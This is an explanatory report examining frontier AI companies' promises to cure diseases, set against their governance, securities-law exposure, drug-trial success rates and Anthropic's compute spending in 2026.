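# Frontier AI developers' promises of medical cures compared with their commercial priorities

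## The promise, the business and the question between them

*Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X in August 2026 that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring". In November, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), he told investors in a video promoting the company's shares that cancer would be a relic of the past in less than a decade.

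Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other leaders in the field make similar promises. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of cures for all diseases within the next decade, and Elon Musk has spoken of giving everyone the medical care that an American president receives, according to the Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. Yet Anthropic's growth comes largely from businesses that use its models to write software and handle office work. Selling such tools may pay for the cures, or the talk of cures may help these companies win permission to build what they would build anyway.

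### The companies and who controls them

Former OpenAI researchers, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models, and most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth roughly $1.8 trillion at that day's close, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

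Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered whether he was the right owner.

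Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, in the versions up to 2024 that Willison (2026) quotes, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". The wording is broad and contains nothing about medicine, so directors could spend nothing on disease research and still claim to be pursuing this purpose. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Anthropic also warned investors that it could not assure them it would achieve the purpose. The warning appeared in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public.

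Outside shareholders have little power to change Anthropic's priorities because its seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, though filling one of those seats also requires the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Gadinis adds that the trustees cannot direct everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of directors. The commentator Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Two people with careers in health have oversight roles. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, serves on the board's safety and risk committee. The founders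 therefore mostly decide how much Anthropic spends on medicine, within any limits imposed by its lenders and its bills.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. In a restructuring in October 2025, that business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation appoints every member of OpenAI Group's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But it received only 26% of the equity in the restructuring, plus a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company reaches a set valuation; some critics thought a fair price would have left it with over half the equity, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft held about 27%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures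 under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion on paper, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this wealth depends on OpenAI's commercial success, and so does the Foundation's capacity to pay for medical research.

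Google DeepMind is a research laboratory inside Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a listed corporation with no public benefit clause. Google does its drug discovery largely through Isomorphic Labs, a spinoff that Hassabis also leads. Isomorphic recently raised $2.1 billion and has research collaborations with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, according to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix*. Isomorphic works only on drug discovery, so its money is easier to attribute to medicine than a general-purpose laboratory's.

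Meta and xAI also train frontier models, but they matter here mainly for comparison. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and xAI, Musk's AI company, is now a subsidiary of his rocket company, SpaceX.

These legal forms permit directors to put medicine ahead of profit but don't require it. Google included "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the phrase wasn't binding. A public benefit clause is stronger, but it lets directors decide how to measure the benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when public benefit becomes costly.

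### Compute, run rate and the prospectus

Compute means the chips, data centres and power that AI models run on. Developers measure it in money, chip-hours or gigawatts, and it is Anthropic's largest single expense. Developers use compute for training and serving. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over enormous quantities of data. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model for customers, who often pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes. Many chips can be used for either, so it is hard to tell from a data centre's size what its owner uses it for.

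Developers must order compute a year or two before they know what customers will buy. Ghaffary and Forgash (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* that Amodei described this problem to an audience at the bank JPMorgan. Anthropic cannot serve customers or invent new technology if it buys too little compute, but it can overextend itself financially if it buys too much. Any computing time for biology has to come from the same uncertain supply.

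A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October 2026, equivalent to about $6.75 billion a month. Its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, according to Business Today. Both figures can be right because the company was growing fast, but only the second is money it had already earned. Dividing a year's medical spending by the run rate would make medicine's share of revenue look smaller than it was.

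In the United States, companies file the prospectus on Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version followed in late October. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A prospectus deserves more weight than a post on X because investors can sue over false statements in it. The risk of lawsuits also encourages companies to attach warnings to every ambition.

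Much of the medical promise depends on "powerful AI", Amodei's name for a model that is better than leading experts in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described such systems controlling laboratory equipment and running for weeks with little human help, and listed faster drug discovery among the results, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. The boldest predictions about disease assume that this technology arrives, so they don't forecast what a current chatbot can do for a hospital.

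### From an idea to an approved medicine

A new drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists or biologists look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it, and test it in cells and animals. This work is called preclinical because it comes before anyone gives the compound to a person. Clinical trials follow in three phases, and then a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence.

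The most widely used figures for human trials come from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, which the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, published with two data firms in 2021. It covers 9,704 drug programmes. For the work before human trials, *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) gives estimates based on industry benchmarks and experience at Eli Lilly.

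| Stage | What happens | Average length | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical | Finding a compound, then testing it in cells and animals | 5.5 years | about 35% |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in a small group of people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Early signs of effect, usually in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Proof of effect, often in thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
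| Regulatory review | Officials examine the full evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the success rates of the four human stages gives about 7.9%, so roughly one drug in thirteen that enters Phase 1 reaches approval. The rates are lower for the diseases Amodei named in his video: 5.3% in cancer, 4.8% in heart and circulatory disease, 5.9% in neurology, which includes Alzheimer's, and 7.3% in psychiatry. The average time from first human trial to approval is 10.5 years. At that pace, a drug that entered Phase 1 on the day the video appeared would reach patients in 2037, after his decade had ended.

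These averages predate the current generation of models, and urgent drugs can move much faster. AI developers propose to change this process, and the table shows where a change would matter most. Phase 2 has the lowest pass rate, often because the drug works as intended but the disease does not respond, so an AI system that picked better targets could prevent many failed trials. Speeding up the search for compounds would affect only part of the first row. An approved drug is also not necessarily a cure. Many approved cancer drugs extend life by months, and eliminating a disease would take many successful medicines and a way of getting them to everyone who needs them.

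### Sincerity, truth and function

Legitimation means giving reasons that lead others to accept an activity as rightful, whether or not the speaker believes them. A mining company that promises jobs to a valley is engaged in legitimation, even if the jobs are real. Frontier developers need acceptance from several groups, including investors, governments and people who live near data centres. Amodei used a related phrase in the November video, "the license to operate that society trusts". He tied this licence to handling AI's risks well, and did not say that the promise of cures would earn it.

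Arguments about the medical promise often run together three separate questions.

- **Sincerity:** does the speaker believe it?
- **Truth:** is the promised result likely to happen, on the promised schedule?
- **Function:** does making the promise help the company gain acceptance, money or freedom to act?

Evidence on one of these settles little about the others. Amodei began his career in biology, and on the day Anthropic listed he traced its mission to his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. That is good reason to think he means what he says, but it doesn't affect how long a Phase 3 trial takes. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Kalinic reports that Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, called the November prediction amazing if true and "not likely". One can agree with Ricks about the forecast without doubting Amodei's honesty.

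Promises of medical cures serve different purposes for different audiences. Three people familiar with Anthropic's pitch to prospective investors told Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues, in *Growth-slowdown dynamics*, that the company pointed in some meetings to its biology research and AI's potential to cure disease. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers in digital health, told Axios that the industry's move into medicine was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". His remark is an informed opinion about motive and effect, not a measurement of whether anyone's mind changed.

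A sincere promise can serve this purpose well, perhaps better than a cynical one. Amodei's story about his father is moving because it is personal, and he told it on the day his company's shares went on sale. A promise's usefulness to the company doesn't prove that it is a lie, but relying on it can do harm even if the speaker believes it.

The distinction also partly resolves the apparent conflict between Amodei's August post and his November statement. The post was mostly about the claim's effect on the public. Amodei thought the claim had stopped persuading people, and added that "actually curing cancer" would work. He blamed the public mood on "a crisis of trust", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reported. The November statement was a prediction, which he could make while still holding that view. It is still odd that he repeated to investors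 a claim he believed most people found deceptive.

### Putting the promise to the test

A fair check of a promise starts with its exact words, date and conditions, because a leader's phrasing can shift within days. Three days after the video appeared, Amodei told the JPMorgan audience that Anthropic "tends to under promise and over deliver", according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*. The next step is to trace where the compute goes, which products earn the money, and how much money and how many staff go to medicine. The third is to judge results by the stages of drug development. The last is to test the rival explanations, that commerce pays for the cures or that the promise wins permission, because each has to account for the whole record.

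No single figure can show whether the promise of cures shapes what a developer does. Suppose a developer uses 2% of its compute for biology. A defender could argue that training a better general model is also medical research, because the same model will later design drugs, and that customers who want code are paying for it. A critic could reply that the company would have trained the same model if nobody had ever been ill. The lack of an approved drug by 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because even a successful programme begun three years earlier would normally still be in the laboratory or in early trials.

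Large sums can mislead as well. A billion dollars would transform most disease charities but is a tiny share of the budget of a company that has committed hundreds of billions to chips. The relevant comparison is often opportunity cost, meaning what the same money, staff or compute would have achieved in its best alternative use, but nobody publishes that figure.

The companies also disclose different amounts. Anthropic has opened its accounts to public investors, OpenAI has yet to publish a prospectus, and Alphabet reports DeepMind and Isomorphic within larger items in its group accounts. A company can therefore look worse just because it has disclosed more. The best evidence of a developer's priorities would be a decision that forced it to choose between medicine and revenue, such as whether to give scarce chips to paying customers or to a biology project.

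## Recording what was promised, and on what conditions

A record of a medical promise should include the speaker, the date, the audience, the exact outcome, the deadline, and the condition from which the deadline runs. For example, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*, Amodei told a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025 that AI could double the human lifespan in as little as five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right". He reasoned that if biologists would need a century to double lifespans, and if AI can fit that century into five to ten years, then doubling them in that time is "not at all crazy". Recording this as "Amodei: lifespans will double by 2035" would omit the conditions he attached.

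The promised outcome needs particular care because leaders describe it in similar phrases that mean different things. Someone could "figure out how to cure" cancer in a laboratory without any patient getting better. If it is "possible to cure" a disease, a working treatment exists, though perhaps not for everyone. A disease becomes a "relic of the past" only when prevention or treatment has reached nearly everyone who would otherwise have it, as happened with smallpox.

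### Amodei's essay of October 2024

The forecast that Amodei has repeated ever since comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on his own website. He described what the world might look like "if everything goes right" and warned that the description would consist of guesses. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he declined to argue about the timing. He assumed it would come reasonably soon and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after that. The forecast therefore has no fixed deadline, because the five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives.

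The essay's definition of powerful AI is demanding. The AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work alone for long periods, and be able to do anything a person working at a computer can do. Its owner must also be able to run millions of copies at once, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A single model that beats experts in an examination would not meet this definition.

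He then asked what would hold such a country back, and gave five answers:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another. Amodei's own example of a project with a possible minimum duration, however clever the researchers, was a cure for cancer.
- **Missing data.** More intelligence doesn't help where nobody has made the measurement. Biology has plenty of data but little that isolates one effect from thousands of others.
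- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly better than people do now.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws on clinical trials, the behaviour of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws**, which nobody can get round at all.

Amodei expected AI to find ways past some of these obstacles over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments.

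His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thought more talent could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more, for several reasons. The same few people often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial system behind the gene-editing technique CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. Successful projects were often small and poorly funded. And because many discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them at the same time.

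A tenfold speedup fits 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress into five to ten. Amodei explained that he didn't assume a hundredfold speedup because some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. He was therefore very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year, although he was open to the idea of a thousand years' worth in five to ten.

The argument is weak on clinical trials. Amodei conceded that trials are slow, but attributed much of the delay to drugs that barely work, since researchers need thousands of patients to measure a small benefit. A drug with a large effect gets through faster, and his example was the Covid vaccines, which he said took nine months. He then assumed that each drug would take roughly a year from start to finish, and allowed for a few attempts. The average time from first human trial to approval, given earlier, is ten years. So the forecast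 depends both on powerful AI and on the new drugs working so well that testing them takes a fraction of the usual time. Later versions of the promise leave out the second condition.

The outcomes in the essay differ from disease to disease, and most come with a reservation.

| Illness | What Amodei expected | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
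| Cancer | Elimination of most cancer; cuts of 95% or more in deaths and new cases "seem possible" | Probably the hardest to destroy fully; some rare cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening, and perhaps cures by gene editing | Conditions affecting a large share of the body's cells may hold out longest |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Existing damage may be very difficult to reverse |
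| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Improved treatment | Most seem easier than cancer and Alzheimer's |
| Mental illness | Most can "probably be cured" | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder; he is no expert in psychiatry |

The cancer entry can be roughly checked because Amodei based it on a death rate that has been falling by about 2% a year. If that decline continued, compounded annually, the rate would be down by 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100. A 95% cut would take about 148 years. "Most cancer" is therefore a fair description of a century's progress at the present pace, but a 95% cut would require more. Amodei did point to further advances, including drugs that stop tumours in their infancy and treatments fitted to each patient's cancer. Those advances are uncertain in their own right, and a tenfold speed-up of the existing trend wouldn't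 produce them by itself.

The headline claim is also harder to test than the claims in the table, which can be checked by counting deaths and diagnoses. Nobody can prove that AI has delivered "a century" of progress in biology, because nobody can observe what biologists would have achieved without it between 2024 and 2124.

### Altman, Hassabis and Musk

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written less about disease and committed himself to less. In *The Intelligence Age*, posted on his website in September 2024, he suggested that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, but said it might take longer. Three thousand days from then is December 2032. The triumphs he listed were fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics. On health, he mentioned only a hope for better healthcare and AI assistants that would coordinate a patient's care, so it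 is a mistake to cite the essay as a promise to cure disease.

He went further in *Three Observations*, in February 2025, writing that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases". He claimed only that people can imagine this outcome, and he gave no date. *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, discusses what would follow if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. That speed-up is close to Amodei's tenfold one and is again hypothetical.

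Altman's best-known public statement about medicine dates from September 2025. In *Abundant Intelligence*, he wrote that if AI stayed on the path OpenAI expected, then maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute it could "figure out how to cure cancer". He then suggested personal tutoring for every student on earth as another use for the same 10 gigawatts. The promise is to learn how to cure cancer, which is well short of curing patients, and it has no deadline.

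Altman's 10-gigawatt condition is imprecise because he didn't specify how long the chips would run. A gigawatt measures power, the rate at which a data centre uses electricity, and running 10 gigawatts of chips for a week would be a very different research effort from running them for ten years. OpenAI could also build the full capacity and use it for anything without keeping or breaking its chief executive's promise.

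In April 2025, Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks, and that one day "maybe" it could help cure all disease. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked, "The end of disease?", Hassabis replied that this was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", which means by around 2035. He attached no condition beyond "maybe". The best-known phrase in the exchange, "the end of disease", was Pelley's, although Hassabis accepted it.

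By November 2026 the claim about designing drugs had become broader. NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?* presented it as a prediction that AI could shorten a decade of pharmaceutical research and development to weeks. Hassabis had been talking about designing molecules, but development also includes trials in people.

Musk's promise of presidential medical care for everyone differs from promises of cures because it offers access to care. Better access could save many lives without curing any disease that is now incurable. In Financial Express's account, the care comes "eventually", so the promise has no deadline.

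### From the August post to the investor video

Amodei's post of 15 August 2026 answered critics who thought his public messages about AI too gloomy. Most people quote only one of its two parts. In the first, Constantin reported, he conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". This part also contains his remark about the cancer cliché. In the second, he repeated the promise, writing that "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*. He granted that this might sound crazy to ordinary people and to biologists.

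A reader who saw only the first part of Amodei's statement would think he had given up on the promise, and one who saw only the second would miss his admission that nobody had yet kept it. The two parts are consistent, because a company can have delivered nothing so far and still expect to deliver soon.

The forecast fits less well with what he said a few weeks earlier. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that he told the medical news site STAT in July that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them, and the infrastructure around science. Ten years of progress a year is the tenfold speed-up in the essay, so by his own account the fast decade had not begun in July. For most disease to be curable within five to ten years of August, powerful AI would have to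 arrive almost at once, or biology would have to advance even faster than the essay supposed.

Amodei's dates have hardly moved. Near the end of the health section of his 2024 essay, he imagined the whole list coming true in 7 to 12 years, or between late 2031 and late 2036, which he said would fit "an aggressive AI timeline". Five to ten years from August 2026 gives almost the same period, August 2031 to August 2036. But in 2024 he presented those dates as the result if AI arrived early, and by 2026 he expected them.

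The post also contained a smaller promise with a much nearer date. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was rapidly expanding its work in biology and medicine and expected early signs of progress in the coming months. Almost any laboratory finding could count as an "early sign", but readers can start looking for one well before the 2030s.

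Anthropic made its medical claims to investors in more guarded language. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, is dated 26 October and marked as incomplete and subject to change. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, quotes the main passages on biology. In one, the company says it believes AI "will profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". It is fairly firm about faster research but tentative about cures, putting the word "potentially" before its list of diseases (cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases). In another passage, it writes that AI could, "if managed well", bring cures for major diseases "within reach". Neither passage gives a deadline.

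In these sentences, Anthropic makes a forecast about AI and does not promise to cure anything itself. The forecast would still come true if a rival's model, or a university using one, produced the cures, though Anthropic's shareholders might get nothing from it. Anthropic claims far less about its own work. It reports that it has started making biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". That claim is hedged three times, and it concerns a research tool rather than a treatment.

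The deadline reappeared fifteen days after the filing, in a 42-minute video that Anthropic released on 10 November for its investor roadshow, the round of presentations that precedes a share sale. According to Financial Express, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In a separate sentence he said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles".

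The list of diseases had also changed. It added mental illness, which the prospectus passage doesn't name, and omitted genetic and infectious diseases. The essay had promised only "improved treatment" for heart disease. For Alzheimer's, it had offered prevention but warned that people who already had the disease might not recover. Even if prevention became perfect tomorrow, many of those people would still have Alzheimer's in ten years.

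Some of this boldness was there from the start. At the end of a long argument in the 2024 essay, Amodei also wrote that he hoped his friends' children would grow up to hear of disease the way people now hear of scurvy or bubonic plague. The "relics" in the 2026 video are the same image, now presented as a forecast rather than a hope.

The table below compares the four statements. For the post, the prospectus and the video, it covers the forecasting sentences quoted above.

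| | Essay, October 2024 | Post on X, August 2026 | Prospectus, October 2026 | Investor video, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | General readers | The public | Investors and regulators | Investors |
| Outcome | Cure, prevention or better treatment, depending on the disease | "Possible to cure most human disease" | Faster research, "potentially curing" named diseases | Four kinds of illness become "relics of the past" |
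| Deadline | 5–10 years | About 5–10 years | None | Less than a decade |
| When the clock starts | When powerful AI arrives | On the date of the post | No clock | On the date of the video |
| Must AI go well? | Yes: "if everything goes right" | Not stated | Yes: "if managed well" | Yes, but in the "age of miracles" sentence |
| Must trials get faster? | Yes, with reasons | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
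| Expression of doubt | "Could very easily be wrong" | "As crazy as it may sound" | "We believe", "potentially" | "I think" |

The condition that lasted longest, "if we do this right", is also the vaguest. It can excuse any failure, since the speaker can always reply that somebody did it wrong. The arrival of powerful AI would have been easier to check, at least roughly, but all three statements of 2026 omit that condition. Amodei may have thought powerful AI was so close that he no longer needed to state it. At Davos he had predicted systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. But that is also a forecast, and an investor who watched the video without knowing the essay wouldn't have learned that the predicted cures depend on it.

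### Forecasts a company can be sued over

A chief executive who makes a wild prediction at a conference mostly risks embarrassment. But once a company prepares to sell shares to the public, US law restricts its public statements and holds it responsible for them.

The restrictions are called "gun-jumping" rules because they stop a company from promoting its shares before investors have the official documents. Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reported that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in May that he would welcome reform of rules that had not been updated in more than 20 years. Anthropic's notice of 1 June about its confidential draft shows their effect. The company cited the SEC rule that permits such notices, announced a possible offering, and said that it had not yet set a price or the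 number of shares. Amodei published his August post between this notice and the public filing. He was writing about public trust, not shares, so it isn't obvious that the post counted as promotion of the offering, but he made a ten-year medical forecast when his company had reason to be careful about forecasts.

The prospectus carries the heaviest liability, because under the Securities Act of 1933 buyers who sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement don't have to prove anyone meant to deceive them. A false statement is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

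Companies that are already listed have a legal protection for forecasts, known as the safe harbour. Broadly, a company that labels a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings is not liable to private investors if the forecast fails. Congress created the protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 so that managers could discuss the future without being sued whenever they were wrong.

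Anthropic could not use this protection for its share sale, for two reasons. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits the protection to issuers that already have to file regular reports with the SEC when they make the statement. The section also excludes forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Buyers in a first offering have no past reports against which to judge the managers' predictions, so it makes some sense to give these buyers more protection.

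A company in this position can still invoke "bespeaks caution", a doctrine developed by American courts under which a forecast with adequate warnings might not mislead a reasonable investor. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that both private and public companies can rely on the doctrine, and that it generally requires enough cautionary language and no intent to deceive. The exact standard varies between federal courts.

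The words "we believe" also help protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honestly held opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. The phrase therefore gives Anthropic some legal protection when it writes "we believe that AI will profoundly accelerate" progress, though a reader could easily mistake it for modesty.

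This explains much of the prospectus's caution. Of its 335 pages, 93 list risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One is that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Wired reported a more ordinary admission in the risk factors, that Anthropic is inexperienced in laboratory work and drug development. Amodei's essay makes no similar admission because it discusses the obstacles facing biology as a whole. A company can be right that AI will transform medicine and still fail at running a laboratory, recruiting patients for a trial or satisfying a regulator.

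Anthropic's admission deserves more weight than the surrounding boilerplate because it is specific, it counts against the company's interest, and investors could have sued if Anthropic had known of the weakness and hidden it. But it doesn't show that Anthropic expects to fail, since lawyers tell companies to list every risk they can think of.

Unlike the conference talks, the video is promotion that can carry liability. Under SEC rules, a recorded roadshow generally counts as a written offer, and buyers can sue over material misstatements in it, though the company has a defence if it took reasonable care. Kalinic quotes the biotech executive Rami Elghandour, who had a point when he wrote that "these are insane things to say in an IPO pitch".

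Even so, the legal danger from the "relics" sentence is probably small. A court would ask whether Amodei believed it, and there is good evidence that he did. It would also consider the warnings in the prospectus, and might decide that no reasonable investor would value shares on the prospect of ending heart disease. Claims over the contents of an offering generally expire three years after it, which for Anthropic means November 2029. Fraud claims, which require proof of intent or recklessness, expire after five. Amodei's decade ends in 2036, so investors will lose the right to sue years before anyone can tell whether he was right.

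Alphabet has long filed regular reports, so it can in principle claim the safe harbour for forecasts that Hassabis makes on its behalf. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, and Altman's essays on compute and cancer appeared well before any prospectus. Anthropic is now listed and can use the safe harbour for new forecasts unconnected with the offering. Its medical predictions from 2027 onwards will have more legal protection than those of November 2026, so bolder language after the listing would not by itself indicate better evidence.

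### How the promises get misquoted

The most common mistake with Amodei's essay is to count its timeline from the date of publication rather than from the arrival of powerful AI. A podcast that reads essays aloud posted the text with a summary written partly by Anthropic's Claude. In the summary, powerful AI could transform the world "within the next 5-10 years", which would mean 2029 to 2034. The essay's early case was 2031 to 2036, and if powerful AI arrived in 2030, the period would be 2035 to 2040. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post written within days of the essay's publication, avoided the error by quoting the whole sentence, including the words "after powerful AI is developed".

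People who know the essay well can make the opposite mistake and read its condition into statements that lack it. IBTimes UK wrote that Amodei was not claiming that today's AI would produce cures within a fixed number of years. That is a fair account of the essay but not of the video, in which he set a limit of less than a decade from the day he spoke. Each statement needs its own entry in the record because a speaker can add or drop conditions from one statement to the next.

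Headlines tend to strengthen the verb. NDTV Profit turned "relics of the past" into "To Be Cured In 10 Years?", with the question mark as the only hedge. Similarly, "Maybe AI can figure out how to cure cancer" becomes "AI will cure cancer" once "maybe" and "figure out how to" are dropped. But LBC's *AI can help cure cancer, Anthropic suggests in filing* made the prospectus sound milder than it was. Anthropic had written "potentially curing", which is uncertain about whether a cure will come but gives AI full credit if it does. "Can help cure" is more certain but claims less, since a better microscope can also help cure cancer.

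A last mistake is to call a promise broken before it is due. None of the dated forecasts described here is due before the 2030s, except for the "early signs" that Amodei expected within months of August 2026.

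## Measuring where the computing power goes

The promised cures aren't due until the 2030s, so for now the best evidence of a developer's priorities is how it uses its resources. Compute is the most informative resource to track because it is scarce and expensive. Anthropic wrote in its updated prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). To give its biologists more chips, a company in that position must take them from customers or another research team, or rent extra capacity at short notice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic pays significantly more for short-notice capacity than for capacity under multi-year contracts.

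In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 57% of its $17.5 billion in total operating expenses.

Computing power is hard to divide by use because one general model serves every use. Claude answers an oncologist and a tax accountant with the same model, produced by one training run and often running on the same kind of chip. Anthropic runs training, research and serving from a common pool of compute and doesn't publish its method for dividing it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company also records the expense when capacity becomes available, whether or not anyone uses it. The accounts therefore show how much compute Anthropic bought, but only roughly how the company used it.

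### Anthropic's first half of 2026

Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026. It also reported a cost of revenue of $2.38 billion, essentially the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that up to $640 million of the rest went to serving free users, and $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

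| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving free users | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

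The last row is the total minus the two rows above it, so any error in those rows carries over. If free users cost less than $640 million, for example, research cost more than $5.93 billion.

On these figures, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two-thirds. Roughly 70% of the additional $6.6 billion that Anthropic spent went to these uses, while customers wanted more compute than the company could supply. Anthropic was evidently willing to forgo some sales to build its next models, though it presumably expected those models to bring in more sales later.

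The breakdown isn't split by field, so investors can't tell from it how much compute went to medicine, law, software or advertising.

### What the research compute is for

Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models" depends on access to enormous and growing amounts of compute (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This explanation covers frontier models in general, whatever their eventual use.

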